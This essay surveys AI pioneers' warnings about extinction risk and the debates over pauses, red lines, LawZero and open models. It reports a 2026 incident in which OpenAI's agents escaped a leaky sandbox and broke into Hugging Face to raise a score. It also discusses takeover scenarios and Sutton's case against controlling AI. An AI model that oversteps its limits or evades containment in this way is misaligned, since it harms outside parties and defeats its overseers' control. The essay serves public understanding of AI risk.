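In its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety asked for little more than agreement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The introduction explains that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Researchers who each think they are alone in worrying may all keep quiet. A public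 list of signatories can change that, which mattered because, by Krueger's account, extinction was a taboo topic in the field.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton, who had left Google a month earlier, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The three executives gave up little by signing, because they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority but did not commit to any particular action. Their companies continued to train larger models.

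That October, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, including Russell, Krueger and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published detailed recommendations. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that safety accounted for 1 to 3% of AI publications. They wanted regulators to give outside auditors access to frontier models from the start of development, and to hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. They also said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it.

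People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could all support this programme, because the strict requirements take effect only when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Until there are laws, companies would make similar "if-then" commitments. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, it will withhold the model until specified safeguards are ready. Sceptics who think no model will ever be able to do this could also agree, since they would expect the commitment never to take effect.

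The scheme depends heavily on the tests, because if a test misses the capability, the promise never takes effect. Bengio and colleagues, Krueger among them, accept that current tests can't reliably rule out a danger. A model that doesn't show an ability in one setting may show it in a slightly different one, or after further training. They therefore ask for large safety margins and put the burden of proof on developers, who would each have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this, but it's much harder for AI because, as the paper acknowledges, researchers can so far test large models only by trial and error.

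Some of this came about voluntarily. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* note that major AI companies acknowledged the need for red lines at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The summit took place the week *Science* published the paper, so the published version can't have influenced it much, though the preprint had been available for seven months. The spending target seems to have had no effect. In his letter of October 2026, Bengio was still complaining that AI safety research "has been deprioritized".

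### From conditions to bans

In 2025 Hinton and Bengio endorsed outright prohibitions. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as supporters, including ten Nobel laureates and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is also on the campaign's list.

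A red line is stricter than an if-then commitment because it prohibits a use or behaviour under any circumstances, whatever safeguards the developer offers. The organisers' examples include letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons and the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. They argue that such limits are feasible because even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross borders. But the campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made it easier to collect signatures from both former presidents and AI executives, but it left the most contentious work still to be done, with about 15 months until the campaign's deadline.

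The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reports more than 2,000 initial signatories, among them Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The institute later counted more than 71,000 signatories.

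The ban proposed in the 2025 statement would not affect existing models, but it has no end date. It would stay in place while scientists disagreed, whereas the pause letter would have let training restart after six months even if experts were still arguing. A pioneer such as LeCun who thinks the danger is exaggerated therefore couldn't get the ban lifted without persuading most of his opponents.

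It is hard to say exactly what a government would forbid. A ban on *developing* superintelligence has to apply before any such system exists, so officials would need an earlier sign to act on, perhaps the computing power used in a training run or the share of research that AI does by itself. The pause letter had a vague reference point in GPT-4, but the 2025 statement has none.

Hinton's signature is a little surprising, given what he said about the pause in 2023. He may have come to think that governments could enforce a ban. Or he may have signed without expecting a ban, in the same spirit as most of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees.

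### Tools for slowing everyone at once

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that OpenAI's agents didn't come to see people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

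Later that month, employees of the leading companies published their own open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The commentator thezvi, who strongly supports it, reproduces the text and its first 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The employees warn that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

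The employees of 2026 asked for tools first because of competition between companies. Two companies that would both rather slow down together than race may still each refuse to go first, because a company that slows alone falls behind. A promise from its rival doesn't help much unless the company can check it. The signatories of 2023 had demanded a verifiable pause when nobody had a way to verify one, and the employees were asking for the tools to do that.

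About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by 28 July, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. These rough figures use headcounts from LinkedIn. The signatories were unusually senior, though, and included Amodei, his Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Pachocki, as well as Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and Dawn Song of Meta, who had both worked on the *Science* paper. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. thezvi partly attributes this support to the wording. The employees distinguished preparing to slow down from slowing down, avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown", and didn't spell out the worst dangers. The extinction statement had also won executives' support by asking little of them, but the employees at least asked a government for something specific.

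Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done. On 28 August, however, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model. Each company had decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, the weakness that the employees' letter was meant to address.

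Amodei took up the employees' phrase on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed outside evaluators based inside AI companies, then industry coordination on the pace of progress, and finally cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators can tell outsiders what is going on, but this won't slow development unless someone has the power to act on their findings.

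Hinton and Bengio asked governments for that power on 28 September, in the paper on an intelligence explosion. It had 22 authors and came out through a Cambridge programme on AI science and policy, according to 최 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망*. Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, were co-authors in a personal capacity, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Only a few thousand people now develop the most advanced models, but full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, because AI systems can run many copies at once.

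Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If each generation takes one and a half times as much work to develop as the last, the development times are 12 months, then 9, then just under 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If each takes three times as much work, the times are 12 months, then 18, then 27, and progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

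Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors accept that diminishing returns, hardware limits or the difficulty of full automation could prevent an intelligence explosion. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects arguments that they will. The writer Ramez Naam points out that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short stretches of research, and Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. By contrast, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but it relied on unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders can't check the result.

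This uncertainty supports the paper's first request, for information. Companies would have to report how much of their research is automated, how fast they are progressing, how they divide their research spending, and where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Independent auditors would work inside the companies. Second, the paper asks for means of control, such as limits on how fast capabilities may grow and the power to stop a dangerous experiment. The authors also want emergency plans for shocks to the labour market and for international instability. They warn that once an explosion has begun, it may be too late to act.

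The requests had thus shifted from a single pause with a fixed length and threshold towards permanent mechanisms that could slow every leading developer when needed. In mid-November, thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* still described a collective slowdown by companies or governments as something that might happen. By then, some people no longer wanted to wait for these mechanisms. In lectures that month, Christiano argued that developers should probably slow down immediately, and stay slow until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

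### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 7 September 2026. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI staff hadn't deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

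Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both men still worked at Anthropic. As Nolan reports it, Hubinger's reply endorsed Coxon's warning without arguing about whether to resign, so the disagreement between Hubinger and Coxon shows only in what they did.

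A month later, on 8 October, Bengio published his letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", asking those who truly prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. His name had appeared with Pachocki's and Clark's on the intelligence-explosion paper ten days earlier. The two texts are more consistent than they seem. Bengio writes that he doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it, and staff are the other people who could slow a company down.

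Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the two usual excuses for racing. One is that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China does, and the other is each American company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. The companies can't all be right about that, and he thinks no company in either country is prepared to build AI safely.

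Bengio says he isn't judging researchers who stay at AI companies, and he grants that they have real reasons. They have far more information and resources than the public. A researcher who resigns can no longer study unreleased models, and most of the evidence about how such models misbehave comes from inside the companies. If the most worried people leave, their replacements will probably worry less, and so will the colleagues who decide whether a model is ready for release.

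"Pacing the Frontier" is good evidence for staying at an AI company. More than 1,300 employees eventually signed it, and two of the leading companies endorsed a request that outsiders had been making in other forms for years. But the endorsement committed neither company to slowing down, and Coxon's description of his colleagues is evidence against staying. Bengio quotes him on an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. People who think this way change very little, even though they have access to everything.

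Coxon's resignation also prompted two senior colleagues to say publicly how worried they were, an effect that neither side of the argument quite accounts for. Their statements carried weight because they still worked at Anthropic. They might not have spoken if he had stayed, but if they had already left, their statements would have resembled the earlier resignations that Nolan describes as not uncommon in the industry.

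Self-interest could distort judgement on both sides. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, which gives employees who own part of the company a strong reason to think their work there is useful. Bengio was recruiting, and he writes in the letter that LawZero and similar organisations lack time "and people like you".

Christiano made the opposite move to Coxon in the same week, announcing that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team to reduce the risks while warning that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, which governs safety practices across the company, and he still called for a slowdown in November. Most of the people Bengio was writing to don't sit on such a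 committee. An engineer who helps train the next model contributes to the race daily but has much less say over whether the company releases it.

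## Why do other pioneers reject the warnings?

LeCun, who signed none of the joint letters and statements, thinks that today's language models will never reach human-level intelligence and that people will be able to control the systems that do. Andrew Ng considers the danger too remote to justify rules that would burden developers now. Richard Sutton expects AI to gain power over people's future, much as Hinton fears, but thinks people shouldn't resist. He thinks the most intelligent beings will inevitably end up with the power, and on this central point he contradicts LeCun, who says intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.

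### What LeCun thinks language models lack

LeCun told JoongAng Ilbo in a May 2023 interview that he had never for one second believed superintelligence would wipe out humanity (*AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*). A few weeks later, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he considered talk of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

His main technical argument is that language models learn from text, which leaves out most of how the physical world works. He told the Korean newspaper that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher but an AI system can't. He repeated the comparison in October 2026 in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), adding that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. He says language "turns out to be easy" compared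 with the real world.

Language is easier to predict than video, partly because a model can give a probability to every possible next word but can't list every possible next frame. If a camera pans across a room, the model can't predict the pattern of a carpet that hasn't come into view, and when it has to predict every pixel anyway, it tends to produce a blur. LeCun wants AI to learn a *world model* instead, which predicts what will happen next, and what would happen after a given action, without predicting every detail.

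His design for this is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system turns a video clip into a list of numbers. Another part uses that list, and perhaps an action, to predict the list for the next clip. Training compares the predicted list with the real one. For a video of a busy road, the numbers might capture the cars' positions and speeds but not the leaves on the trees. The system could make every prediction perfect by turning all clips into the same list, so training must also penalise lists that are too similar.

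LeCun supports the approach by comparing a chatbot to a small child, as he did again in Paris in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In his usual version, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The figure somewhat overstates what vision contributes, because successive moments look much alike and people born blind also acquire common sense. The comparison still shows that text isn't the only plentiful source of data.

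With a world model, a system could also plan, by which LeCun means trying out actions in the model before taking any. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says AI needs "mental models of how the world works" and the ability to plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective". He isn't sceptical about human-level AI itself. He told JoongAng Ilbo that he wanted to build machines that plan, have common sense and learn as efficiently as animals do, and that he couldn't say when anyone would manage it.

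### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun pictures superhuman AI as a staff of assistants, and in the Korean interview he says it is an advantage to have employees smarter than oneself. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species, in which rank affected survival and reproduction. AI has no such history, they argued, so it would want power only if its designers gave it that desire.

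The point that AI need not inherit human ambition doesn't answer Bengio's argument, which assumes only that power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. LeCun replies that designers will choose the goals and add limits. In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a fixed module that scores how bad a predicted outcome is. The system chooses the actions with the lowest expected score. Designers could write safety rules, or guardrails, into the module, and learning can't alter it.

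Suppose a robot can carry boxes across a warehouse by either of two routes. One takes 10 seconds and has a 5% chance of hitting somebody, and the other takes 14 seconds and has a 0.1% chance. A guardrail that rules out any plan with more than a 1% chance of a collision forces the robot to take the slower route. The robot can't override this rule because it didn't acquire the rule through learning.

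But the robot learned the 5% risk estimate from data. If its world model wrongly puts the risk at 0.5%, the faster route passes the check and the robot takes it. A system that searches through thousands of plans is also quite likely to find some that look good only because its model is wrong about them. Collisions are also easier to define than deception or harm to society. Fixing the objective protects it from being changed later, but people still have to choose the right one, and Bengio thinks nobody knows how to do that reliably.

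LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe by trial and error, as they made aircraft safe over decades of testing and correction. He told JoongAng Ilbo that delaying research would therefore make things worse. The comparison works for accidents people survive and learn from, but the gravest accident Hinton and Bengio warn of would leave nobody able to correct the design.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to build the alternative. He told Mark Zuckerberg of his decision in November 2025, and Smith (2025) reported that within a month he was in talks to raise money for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, named after his research programme at Meta. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company had raised $1.03 billion by March and was valued at $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's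 investment office.

On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails" and predict the results of their actions. It is aiming at factories, robots, wearable devices and healthcare, and says it will publish its research and release open-source software. It doesn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years, according to *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, an online encyclopaedia entry. Its first official partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients.

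A preprint from 18 November 2026 gives an idea of how far the research has come. Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku asked how a world model could work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) retells their example of a boat pushed off course by an unknown current. In the simplest case, the model predicts that the boat will end up 10 metres east, but it ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres north, so the current must have added the 3 metres. If the boat had headed north instead, it would have ended up 13 metres north.

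The preprint proves that a model trained only on what actually happened can't answer such questions by itself, however much data it has. When the researchers also used the observed outcome, their predictions explained 86–96% of the variation in four physics simulators, up from 38–46%. This works only under certain conditions, such as the current having the same effect whichever way the boat is heading. The result has not been peer reviewed, and a simulator is very different from a real kitchen. But it bears directly on safety, because a system that can tell a bad decision from bad luck is more likely to learn from its mistakes.

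LeCun now also has a financial interest in language models being a dead end. He believed they were one well before he founded his company, so the money doesn't explain his view, though it may make it harder for him to give up.

### Ng and the cost of precaution

Andrew Ng has dismissed the danger since long before ChatGPT. In 2015 he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. When the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI came out in 2023, he replied that AI would be a key part of the solution to pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so anyone who wanted humanity to survive should want AI to advance faster.

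Ng argues that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave general-purpose models alone. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker can't guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. He made this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Regulating the models would burden open-source developers most. A large company can pay lawyers and auditors, but a small team that gives its model away earns nothing from it and can't control what people do with their copies. Ng has also accused some large companies of stoking fears of extinction because they don't want to compete with free software.

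LeCun takes a similar position. He told JoongAng Ilbo that consumer products need regulation but that governments shouldn't regulate the technology itself.

Ng's argument that a badly written law can do harm without preventing any still applies if AI turns out to be dangerous. His comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars is less convincing now. Settlers would have generations to notice that the planet was filling up, whereas Hinton and Bengio warn that AI research could speed up so much that people would have only months. And even if AI could deflect every asteroid, that wouldn't make AI itself safe. Ng invests in AI start-ups, so he has a personal interest in light regulation.

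### Sutton and the case for successors

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Sutton thinks the transfer of power that worries people is inevitable and that they should be proud of it.

In an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argues that digital intelligence, or people augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He gives four reasons: no government or organisation runs the world or speaks for all of humanity; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He thinks this succession could go well or badly.

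Sutton says that how people feel about AI systems is partly a choice. They can treat the systems as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or be horrified. His talk abstract *The future of AI* recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also objects to controlling AI on moral grounds. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that they might eventually assert themselves. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he calls philosophy a hobby and spends his days programming.

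Patel accepts all four steps but isn't reassured. He says that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand them the future just because they were kin. He would want to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asks whether there are any values everyone agrees on. He adds that people have limited control over the future and shouldn't feel entitled to it, and that humanity's record is "far from perfect". But he also says change should be voluntary rather than imposed. It's hard to see how succession can be both inevitable and voluntary, since many people would refuse.

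The first step of Sutton's argument has a related problem. He says succession is inevitable partly because nobody can coordinate the whole world, yet he opposes the joint letters' call for governments to start coordinating on this. "So many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", he says in a report by NUS News, and he warns that central authorities could abuse their power or become authoritarian. That is a serious worry about the remedy, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

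Like LeCun, Sutton doubts that language models lead to human-level AI, but for a different reason. He complains that they imitate what people say and have no goal in the world, so they can't learn from experience whether they were right. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his estimate that they amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Hinton became convinced that machines would overtake people because digital copies can pool what they learn. Sutton says a mind that takes in what a distant copy has learned might also take in viruses or hidden goals. He expects this to be a big problem for future AI systems, though he still thinks merging copies will be very powerful.

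### The Munk Debate

Bengio and LeCun debated in person on 22 June 2023, before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio was joined by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and LeCun by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

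Mitchell called the extinction scenarios ungrounded speculation and suggested that a truly intelligent machine would know what people wanted. But a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else, just as a fraudster understands the victim. Mitchell's complaint about missing evidence was stronger in June 2023 than it is now, since hardly anyone had then seen an AI agent do serious damage. LeCun said that people wouldn't be stupid enough to build something they couldn't control, and predicted that language models would soon be obsolete.

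Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI is an existential threat and 33% opposed it. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* scores the contest by the change in the vote, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won by three percentage points.

Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net swing, which doesn't show how many people changed sides. If 10% had moved towards LeCun and 7% towards Bengio, the swing would have been the same, but 17% would have changed sides. The voting system also failed at the end, so people had to vote later by email, and some may not have done so. With such a small swing, the vote is poor evidence that either side was more persuasive, and it doesn't show who was right.

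### How close is human-level AI?

LeCun's predictions about language models have fared poorly since the debate. Language models aren't obsolete, and the leading AI companies still build on them. In a podcast in January 2022, he said that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Chatbots could soon answer questions about this. By 2025, as Patel reminded Sutton, language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI progress had become "drastically faster" since that summer, according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*.

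LeCun answers that mathematics and programming are the easy cases, because they consist of predictable sequences. A computer can also check the answers by verifying a formal proof or running a program against tests, so a model can practise millions of times and learn from every success. There is no such automatic check for calming a frightened patient or carrying a sofa downstairs. Sutton makes the same distinction, telling Patel that "the empirical world has to be learned", whereas mathematics is closer to computation. Both would say that a chatbot giving the right answer about the table has only learned what a person would write.

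They have a point about robots. But LeCun sets the bar for cars very high, since driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities, even if they can't yet drive everywhere. And the gap in physical skill weakens the claim to human-level intelligence more than it weakens the warnings of danger. A cyberattack on a power grid or a payment system requires no physical skill. AI research consists largely of mathematics and programming, the two fields in which LeCun agrees that language models do well, so they could speed it up without being able to do physical tasks.

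LeCun can reply that faster research on the wrong approach still won't produce human-level AI. That holds only if automated researchers never look for a better approach, including his own. If AMI Labs succeeds, it will bring human-level AI closer. LeCun's doubts about language models are a reason to expect a different kind of machine, and possibly a later one, but not a safe one.

### Were the agents of 2026 doing what they were told?

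The two sides have drawn opposite lessons about the safety of that machine from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that such incidents were "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He argued that OpenAI should have confined them to sandboxes, closed environments for testing software, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed".

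Better containment would probably have stopped the attack, as he says, and Forlini notes that a safety researcher at OpenAI also blames the laboratories' poor grasp of cybersecurity. But he is wrong, or at least too quick, about the instructions, because nobody had asked the agents to attack another company for the sake of a score. The break-in therefore supports Bengio's point that a reward is only a stand-in for what people want.

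LeCun's stronger answer is that these were language models with tools attached, whereas his own systems would check each plan against their guardrails before acting. Nobody can yet test this at the relevant scale. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why an internal representation of the world matters for systems that must anticipate change and decide under uncertainty. LeCun's design would at least give engineers a place to write the rules. For now, the break-in counts against one of his premises. He said in 2023 that people wouldn't be stupid enough to build what they couldn't control, but by his own account one of the leading companies then ran powerful hacking agents in a badly designed sandbox.

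The aftermath fits his comparison with aircraft better. OpenAI contained the agents, investigators published what had happened, and the company paused some training. Whether learning from accidents keeps working depends on how much more capable the systems become between them.

### Who should hold the technology?

LeCun's political argument may be the one he cares about most. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he asked JoongAng Ilbo whether the world would accept one or a few American companies controlling those assistants. If anyone can download the models, no company or government can decide alone what everybody's assistant says. LeCun also advises Project Tapestry, a project to train a large model across countries and companies without collecting their data in one place. Each participant trains a copy locally and shares what the copy has learned,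 a method known as federated learning. It relies on the ability of digital copies to share what they learn, the same property that alarmed Hinton.

LeCun suspects that the warnings serve to keep the technology in a few hands. "Don't listen to CEOs," he told an audience in May 2026, arguing that they have an interest in making their products seem powerful (Fortune, 2026). He was talking mainly about job losses, but he added that some teenagers were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. On 22 November he accused Amodei of exaggerating the risks for years to get open models outlawed and keep power over AI for himself. In the post, which is reproduced in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, he compared Amodei to Ottoman rulers banning the printing press, though NDTV points out that the history is more complicated.

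These explanations don't fit together very well. In October LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings, and described the talk of extinction as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A warning can be sincere and still benefit the person who gives it. But Amodei said in July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Commercial motives also can't explain why Hinton left Google to give his warning.

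Amodei warned a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that once a company releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "it's entirely out of your hands". The company can't monitor use, cut off criminals or fix faults in copies that other people run. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led, likewise says that nobody can recall published weights and that their safeguards are easier to remove. It also finds that open-weight models help research and competition, and that the best of them trail the best closed models by less than a year on prominent tests.

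That short lag is good news for LeCun because it keeps a few companies from having the technology to themselves for long. But it also means that anyone with enough computing power may be able to do next year, without asking permission, whatever the most dangerous closed model can do this year. The Hugging Face break-in can also support either view. A closed company's model carried out the attack, so keeping weights private did not guarantee safety. But OpenAI could stop its agents because it was running them, and nobody could have stopped them all if they had been running on strangers' computers around the world.

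## Which institutions did the worried pioneers found, and how is LawZero meant to work?

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that aims to build a highly capable AI with no goals of its own. Sutskever co-founded a company, Safe Superintelligence Inc., to build superintelligence and make it safe. Russell started a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and later helped set up an international association. Hinton hasn't founded an institution since he left Google and has worked mainly as a speaker.

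LawZero's approach follows from Bengio's 2023 argument. If nobody knows how to give an AI system the right goals, one option is to build a system without goals and use it to check the systems that have them.

### LawZero's money and staff

Bengio began work on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024, after his public warnings failed to slow the companies, according to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. He launched it in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors including Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's science foundation, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety tests and algorithms. It didn't disclose the amount, but Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI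 safety research*, reports that LawZero's total funding had risen to more than US$35 million, so the grant was probably around $5 million or less.

LawZero grew out of Mila and still occupies part of its headquarters. Bengio directs the science and shares the presidency with Sam Ramadori, who used to run a building-management software company. In July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff. Ramadori expected 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually.

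LawZero needed government support to grow on that scale. In February 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In a joint declaration, Canada and Germany also named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). On 16 September the two countries committed up to CAN$300 million, roughly six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025.

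LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada, which it will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. The sum is a maximum, and in their statements the ministers didn't say how the two countries would divide the cost or what LawZero had to achieve to receive the full amount.

LawZero chose to be a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures" (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). If the full sum arrives, two governments will have supplied most of its money. Solomon wants AI built "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of technological sovereignty. Those aims are compatible with safety research for now, but they could conflict with it if the governments decide they quickly want a rival to the American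 chatbots.

### An AI that explains instead of acting

LawZero calls its design Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say an agent has intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals, and argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way Bengio fears. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a program that learns only to match past weather records doesn't prefer sunshine to rain. Bengio and his colleagues want to keep the intelligence, leave out the goals, and limit the system's actions to giving probabilities.

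Scientist AI has two main parts. A *world model* proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. An *inference machine* takes a question and estimates the probability of an answer, giving more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so a theory 10 bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely.

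The system also has to distinguish what people say from what is true. Suppose online shops say that a herbal pill cures colds, and the system starts by giving this a 10% chance. The shops would certainly make the claim if it were true, but there's a 90% chance they would also make it if it were false, so it raises the probability only to 11%. A controlled trial is much better evidence. If trials succeed 80% of the time for pills that work and 5% of the time for pills that don't, one success raises the probability from 11% to 66%. A chatbot that has learned to continue text might just repeat the shops' claim.

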